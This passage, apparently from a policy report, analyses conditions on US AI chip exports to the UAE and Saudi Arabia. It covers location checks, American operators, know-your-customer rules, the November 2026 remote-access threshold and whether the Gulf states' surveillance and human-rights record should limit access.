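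Nvidia's tracking requirement for non-American neoclouds appears to cover Core42, G42's cloud company. But Core42 must "become" American by April 2027 to keep its exemption from licensing. That change could free it from both BIS licences and compulsory tracking, unless Nvidia extends the requirement to American companies. The requirement also depends on Nvidia, which earns money from every chip it sells and can change its own policy.

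### What an American operator controls

Location checks matter less if a trusted company runs the machines. According to Adamson, American hyperscalers were to run about 80% of the UAE's new compute. An operator decides which employees hold administrators' passwords and which customers get chips. It keeps the logs, and even from another country it can close an account or shut down a job. If the operator is American, the US government can also demand its records and prosecute it without an Emirati court's help.

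None of this gives the operator control of the territory where the data centre stands. The host government can send in police, cut off the electricity, refuse entry to inspectors or put pressure on employees who live there. It also has commercial leverage, because a cloud company with billions of dollars invested in a country will hesitate to offend its rulers. There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried any of these methods with an American data centre.

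If the UAE seized a US-run data centre, the operator could lock its accounts and, given enough warning, erase customers' data and models. It probably couldn't disable the chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported Nvidia's statement that its chips have no "kill switches". The UAE would have working hardware but little prospect of replacing it, which would strongly deter a country that wants to stay in the AI business.

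Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 was an early attempt to put an American company in charge of safeguards. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the US and UAE governments. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms. That avoids the Emirati courts, but it leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which would be penalising its own partner and reducing the value of its own investment.

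The July 2026 rule allows G42 and the Emirati government to run chips themselves, and those chips would not have the protection of an American operator. Neither an American operator nor a location check would by itself stop an approved Emirati agency from using the chips for surveillance.

### Checking customers, and who checks the checkers

An American operator still has to find out who its customers are. Under BIS guidance, a chip exporter that sees a warning sign must ask questions, and it can't avoid responsibility by telling its sales staff not to find out. Avellar and Grunewald recommend going further by using software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted owners. They rate such know-your-customer checks as only moderately effective, because the checks happen before the sale and don't reveal what the customer does later. They therefore want auditors to check whether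 the capacity that cloud companies provide matches their customers' declared needs.

Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. A list would expose a Chinese company that rented under its own name, but someone would have to investigate further to find the hidden Chinese owner of a Singaporean shell company.

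BIS has few people to check whether conditions are being met. In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and they were responsible for all controlled goods, not just chips. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect a shortfall even if Congress agrees, and they describe BIS's technology as outdated. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors. Until such a system exists, BIS will depend heavily on information from chipmakers and cloud companies that profit from the sales it regulates.

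### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The main legal limit on Chinese customers' use of cloud computing is a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.

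BIS calculates this figure by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. The highest result counts. Nvidia's specifications give these figures for 8-bit work, without a shortcut called sparsity that BIS doesn't count:

- **H100:** 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip, so the threshold is about 760 chips.
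- **B200:** 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 units per chip, so the threshold is about 330 chips.

That limit is low, since at Heim's 2 kilowatts per B200, 330 chips would use about two-thirds of a megawatt on a 5,000-megawatt campus. A Chinese company below the threshold could still do useful research or run a finished model for its customers, but it could not openly rent enough chips for the frontier training runs that worry Egan most.

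Splitting the work among several sites wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. A single training run across several sites would need links of that kind. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can answer users independently. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. This exemption will be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model.

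Under the UAE's better export status, G42 can import chips without a licence unless it knows they are for a Chinese customer above the threshold. If it takes on such a customer after delivery, whoever owns or operates the data centre must apply for a licence then. Sites that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which gives the Emirati government a reason to watch G42's customers itself.

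The UAE no longer faces routine review in advance. Under the new rule, G42 has to investigate its own customers and report any problems it finds. That should deter a company that hopes for more American chips from serving customers with obvious Chinese connections. The rule is much weaker when a customer's Chinese owner is well hidden, because G42 might honestly miss the connection and BIS would have no application to examine.

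| Condition | Risk it catches | What it misses | Does it cover G42's new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | Installed chips running in the wrong country | Chips in transit or switched off, stolen keys, remote customers | Not by law; the Chip Security Act could change this |
| Fleet Intelligence | Chips moved from their approved site | Remote customers; chips outside Nvidia's requirement | Apparently, while Core42 is a foreign neocloud |
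| Inspections and random recalls | Missing chips | Convincing replicas, remote customers | Nvidia promises site checks; no public US requirement |
| American operator | Unapproved tenants, misuse of staff access | Seizure, host-state pressure, customers with hidden owners | Not required |
| Know-your-customer checks | Customers with traceable Chinese owners | Good shell companies, changes of use after approval | Yes, under the November 2026 rule |
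| Remote-access threshold | Large-scale use by Chinese companies | Use below the threshold, hidden owners, false claims to the recommender exemption | Yes |

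## Deciding whether the surveillance and human-rights record should bar access

Most of the conditions Washington has attached or considered are meant to keep the chips away from China. They would do little to stop the Emirati or Saudi government from using its own chips against its critics. Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief that both countries are undemocratic and have a history of surveillance and human-rights abuses, which would be a concern even if China were not involved.

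### The surveillance and rights record

In 2019 Reuters exposed Project Raven, an Emirati hacking operation that employed former American intelligence officers. It spied on foreign governments, militants and human-rights activists, and some of its targets were American. In 2021 three of the former officers agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges, including charges of breaking arms-export rules. Anwar Gargash, then the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, said that his country had a "cyber capability" but did not target Americans or friendly countries.

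The public evidence about ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, is weaker. The New York Times, relying largely on unnamed American officials, reported in December 2019 that the Emirati government used the app to follow people's conversations and movements. One of the app's founders denied this. The case still matters for chip sales because press reports connected the app's developer to G42.

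Investigators have also linked both governments to Pegasus, Israeli spyware that takes over a phone. SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, says the targets include the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, the Saudi women's rights activist Loujain al-Hathloul and the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. SMEX relies on other people's investigations, some of them strong. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined links that Mansoor received in 2016 and found they would have installed Pegasus. Both governments denied misusing the spyware when a group of newspapers published further allegations in 2021.

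Saudi Arabia also obtained data from inside an American company. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with looking up Saudi critics' private details for the kingdom. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, but the other had left for Saudi Arabia.

Online criticism can bring long prison terms in both countries. An Emirati court gave Mansoor ten years in 2018, largely for social media posts. In 2022, a Saudi court gave Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, 34 years for her tweets. Later rulings shortened the term, and she left prison in 2025. A Saudi court also sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his posts and videos. After an appeal, his sentence became 30 years in prison. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that he was ashamed of the death sentence but could not overrule the judges.

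In January 2024, UN experts reported credible evidence that the UAE had sent weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Amnesty International later identified Chinese weapons in Sudan that it said the UAE had almost certainly passed on. The UAE denies arming either side. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

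No public evidence connects any of these cases to advanced AI chips. Most of the hacking happened before Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and spyware runs on ordinary servers and the victim's phone. The clearest example of AI surveillance is Oyoon, a Dubai police programme that began in 2018, before the chip deals. According to SMEX, it reached its target of 300,000 cameras by 2023 and uses face recognition, number-plate reading and behaviour-analysis software.

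### Four views of what the record should mean

Few participants in the debate want to refuse chips outright because of this record. Langlois, in *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE*, comes closest. He calls the UAE one of the world's leading digital police states and would reject any deal that violates basic human-rights standards. But he would accept low-risk projects in areas such as healthcare and urban planning. Urban planning is a questionable example of a low-risk area, because cameras that help a city manage traffic can also track its residents.

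Regional rights groups tend to ask Gulf governments for better laws rather than ask Washington to ban the sales. *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait's AI Partnership*, from the European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights (ECDHR), calls for enforceable privacy and rights protections, while SMEX wants transparent governance and strict regulation.

Others would sell the chips, but with conditions on how buyers use them. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends building transparency, accountability and other requirements for responsible use into the Gulf partnerships. But Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, writes that the deals come only with commercial-grade security safeguards, and so expects little American pressure on how Gulf governments use AI.

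A third group treats the record mainly as evidence of how far Washington can trust the buyer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warn that both states have "a disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens" and that no amount of American technology will make them fully trustworthy. They would limit Emirati companies to enough chips to train models a generation behind the best, and would give American officials access to check how the chips are used. For this group, Project Raven matters more than the prison sentences because it targeted Americans. The Sudan allegations matter too, since a government that passes on another country's weapons might do the same with chips.

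Janet Egan of CNAS doesn't think democracy can be a prerequisite for access, because the governments involved would never agree to it. She told The Cipher Brief that Washington should look at where its interests and a buyer's align or differ, and bring more countries on board. The Middle East Institute also warns against judging the UAE and Saudi Arabia through a "democracy-versus-autocracy framework", which it thinks would leave an opening for China. The Trump administration takes a similar approach. The Strategist's *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* quotes an American official who wanted to "spread American AI".

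Egan's argument is persuasive against a rule that only democracies may buy chips. It is less useful for deciding whether a secret police force should have them, and someone who agrees with her could still support banning secret police from having them.

### Would refusal reduce surveillance?

Both governments hacked phones and watched their critics without these chips, which is a reason to doubt that refusing access would achieve much. But large language models could help a state go through millions of intercepted messages, which it has never had enough staff to do, and could pick up the sarcasm, slang and hints that keyword searches miss.

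A rough calculation compares how many people and how many AI chips it would take to read a population's messages. If 10 million people each send 100 messages a day, reading them all at ten seconds a message would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour days. If each message is 50 tokens (words or parts of words), a model has to process 50 billion tokens a day. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 7 × 10²¹ operations a day. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a quarter of its top 8-bit speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so roughly 160 of them could process all the messages.

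The government would still have to obtain the messages in readable form, which encrypted apps make difficult. Voice, video and longer analysis would also need more compute. But 160 H100s is only about 0.2% of what G42 received permission to buy in November 2025. Refusing further sales would not keep that much compute from the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because both have already received some of the approved chips. Just Security notes that some Saudi government services are reportedly using Humain's chips.

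Refusing access to the chips could matter more for uses that need more computing power, such as running AI agents that investigate thousands of people at once or search for new ways to hack phones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that large data centres could "turbocharge" both surveillance and cyber capabilities. A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrain these uses more than the bulk reading of messages.

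The argument that China would replace American suppliers is also stronger here than for giant campuses. Huawei can't fill a 5-gigawatt site, but it could probably supply a few hundred chips to a police force. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese systems in the Gulf would let Beijing conduct surveillance there. That would be bad for the United States, but it doesn't make the local government's surveillance less harmful to residents.

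Refusing access would also have drawbacks for those people. SMEX points out that Western systems often misinterpret Arabic dialects and wrongly remove posts, and it thinks models from the region could do better. But a model that can fairly moderate posts in Gulf dialects would also be better at analyzing intercepted messages.

### Complicity, leverage and arms sales

Even if refusal changed nothing in the Gulf, Washington might not want to supply the tools. Under US export rules, controls are meant both to deter abuses and to "distance the United States" from them. The best reply is that AI chips are general-purpose goods, and a supplier isn't responsible for everything its customers do with them. That is a good defence of selling chips to Microsoft for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but it does little to justify selling them without conditions to a security agency with a record of hacking dissidents.

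Supporters of the sales also argue that selling chips gives Washington influence it would lose by refusing. Lawfare describes the deals as a chance to align Gulf technology with American goals. Washington has used that influence before to get G42 to remove Huawei equipment. But that change suited G42's business, and there is no public sign that Washington has asked for anything on surveillance. Gulf rulers would probably resist more strongly if they thought a demand threatened their hold on power. Langlois notes that when the Biden administration pressed Abu Dhabi over a suspected Chinese base, Emirati leaders kept moving closer to Beijing even after work on the site stopped.

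The United States sells advanced weapons to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so refusing them chips may seem inconsistent. Biden stopped selling Saudi Arabia offensive weapons over its bombing of Yemen, then reversed the decision. One response is that the arms sales are the mistake. Another is that Congress is notified of major arms sales, which also come with monitoring of how the buyer uses the weapons. The Emirati armed forces can now buy AI chips with no comparable process, so consistency could equally be a reason to tighten the rules on chips.

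### Human rights in US export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 includes "the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy" among the foreign-policy aims of export controls. BIS used to apply its human-rights policy only to crime-control items, such as restraints and fingerprint equipment. For those items, it asked whether there was evidence that the importing government might have violated human rights.

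BIS changed both parts of that policy in its *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020). Officials now consider human rights in almost every licence application, including those for AI chips. They assess the risk that anyone, inside or outside government, will use the item to abuse human rights. The policy was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

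A bad surveillance or human-rights record doesn't automatically bar a buyer under US law, but it is evidence of how the buyer might use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) explains that reviewers consider the item, the country, the end user, the intended use and any safeguards. So they could approve chips for a Saudi hospital and refuse the same chips to the interior ministry.

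This review happens only when someone applies for a licence, so it covers Humain's future purchases but not those of G42 or Emirati government agencies. The July 2026 rule published in the Federal Register also lets those agencies receive some crime-control items without individual licences, and it does not mention human rights.

BIS still has one strong option, which is to put an Emirati agency or company on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that can receive specified American goods only under a licence. The July rule does not override that list, and by mid-2024 BIS had listed 103 organisations on human-rights grounds. But listing part of a partner's government would be a serious diplomatic step, and BIS would probably need public evidence of abuse first.

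The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) came close to a more general solution when it proposed requiring licences to sell a wide range of controlled goods to foreign police and security bodies, and adding face-recognition systems for mass surveillance to its control list. The police rule would have covered only countries under arms embargoes or similar sanctions, which do not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. A companion proposal covered intelligence agencies in more than 40 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions to Be Tightened to Aid Human Rights Efforts*.

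BIS had still not finished these rules in August 2026, when six members of Congress from both parties urged it to do so. In their letter, they called for a short list of trusted countries that respect human rights and don't spy on the United States (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). Americans would need a licence to do business with police or intelligence agencies in any other country. The UAE and Saudi Arabia seem unlikely to qualify with their present records.

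### What location checks and American operators can detect

Location verification can't reveal this kind of abuse, because a chip used to read dissidents' messages in Abu Dhabi is still in its approved location. Customer checks under the November 2026 remote-access rule wouldn't help much either. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to check whether customers have owners in China or other embargoed countries, and an Emirati ministry would pass.

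An American operator could see more, depending on the service. If it runs the AI model, it can record requests and refuse suspicious ones. If it only rents out chips, it normally sees who the customer is, how many chips are running and how much data moves in and out. But it may be unable to tell whether the customer is analysing hospital records or intercepted calls, especially if the data is encrypted.

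Microsoft's experience in Israel is the best available guide. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for parts of the report. It then cut off some of the unit's services. So an American company can refuse a powerful government customer, but Microsoft acted only after journalists found the problem. Journalists would find it much harder to investigate the Emirati or Saudi security services.

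### A draft rights condition

BIS could add a condition on use to Humain's next licence, or to G42's exemption if it renews it in April 2027. A workable version might read:

1. The buyer may not run the chips for a security body, or rent them to one, without written approval from BIS. A security body is any organisation that arrests, detains, monitors or searches people or uses force for the state, including its contractors. Ambulance, fire and rescue services are exempt.
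2. Nobody may use the chips to identify or track people because of their peaceful speech, religion or ethnicity, or to search intercepted messages without a court order naming the target. This applies even if local law permits it.
3. The operator must keep records of every customer's owners, stated purpose and chip use for five years, and show them to an auditor whom BIS has approved.
4. The operator must report a suspected breach within ten days and suspend the customer. BIS will approve no more chips until it has resolved the case.

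The definition of a security body follows the 2024 proposal. Requiring approval is more practical than a complete ban, since police forces also use AI for harmless work such as planning patrols around traffic accidents. The clause about local law is needed because ECDHR points out that Saudi Arabia's AI rules are mostly non-binding guidelines, so a government could abuse the technology without breaking them.

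An auditor could compare the customer list with company registers, check whether each customer's chip use fits its stated purpose, and interview the operator's staff. These checks should catch a police force that rents thousands of chips under its own name. They would be much less likely to catch a "smart city" contractor that passes its results to the police, or a health ministry that lets the security services search its system. An auditor would also struggle to notice 160 chips among tens of thousands, because ordinary demand varies by more than that from day to day.

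The court-order requirement has a similar weakness, since judges who sentence people to decades in prison for tweets may also approve surveillance of those who write them. And the condition wouldn't apply to Emirati government agencies that buy chips directly unless BIS changed the July rule.

Enforcement would also depend on whether the US government would delay a multibillion-dollar sale over the treatment of Emirati or Saudi citizens. BIS could make breaches harder to ignore by publishing the condition and accepting confidential complaints from exiles, former employees and security researchers. People in these groups uncovered much of what the public knows about Project Raven and Pegasus.
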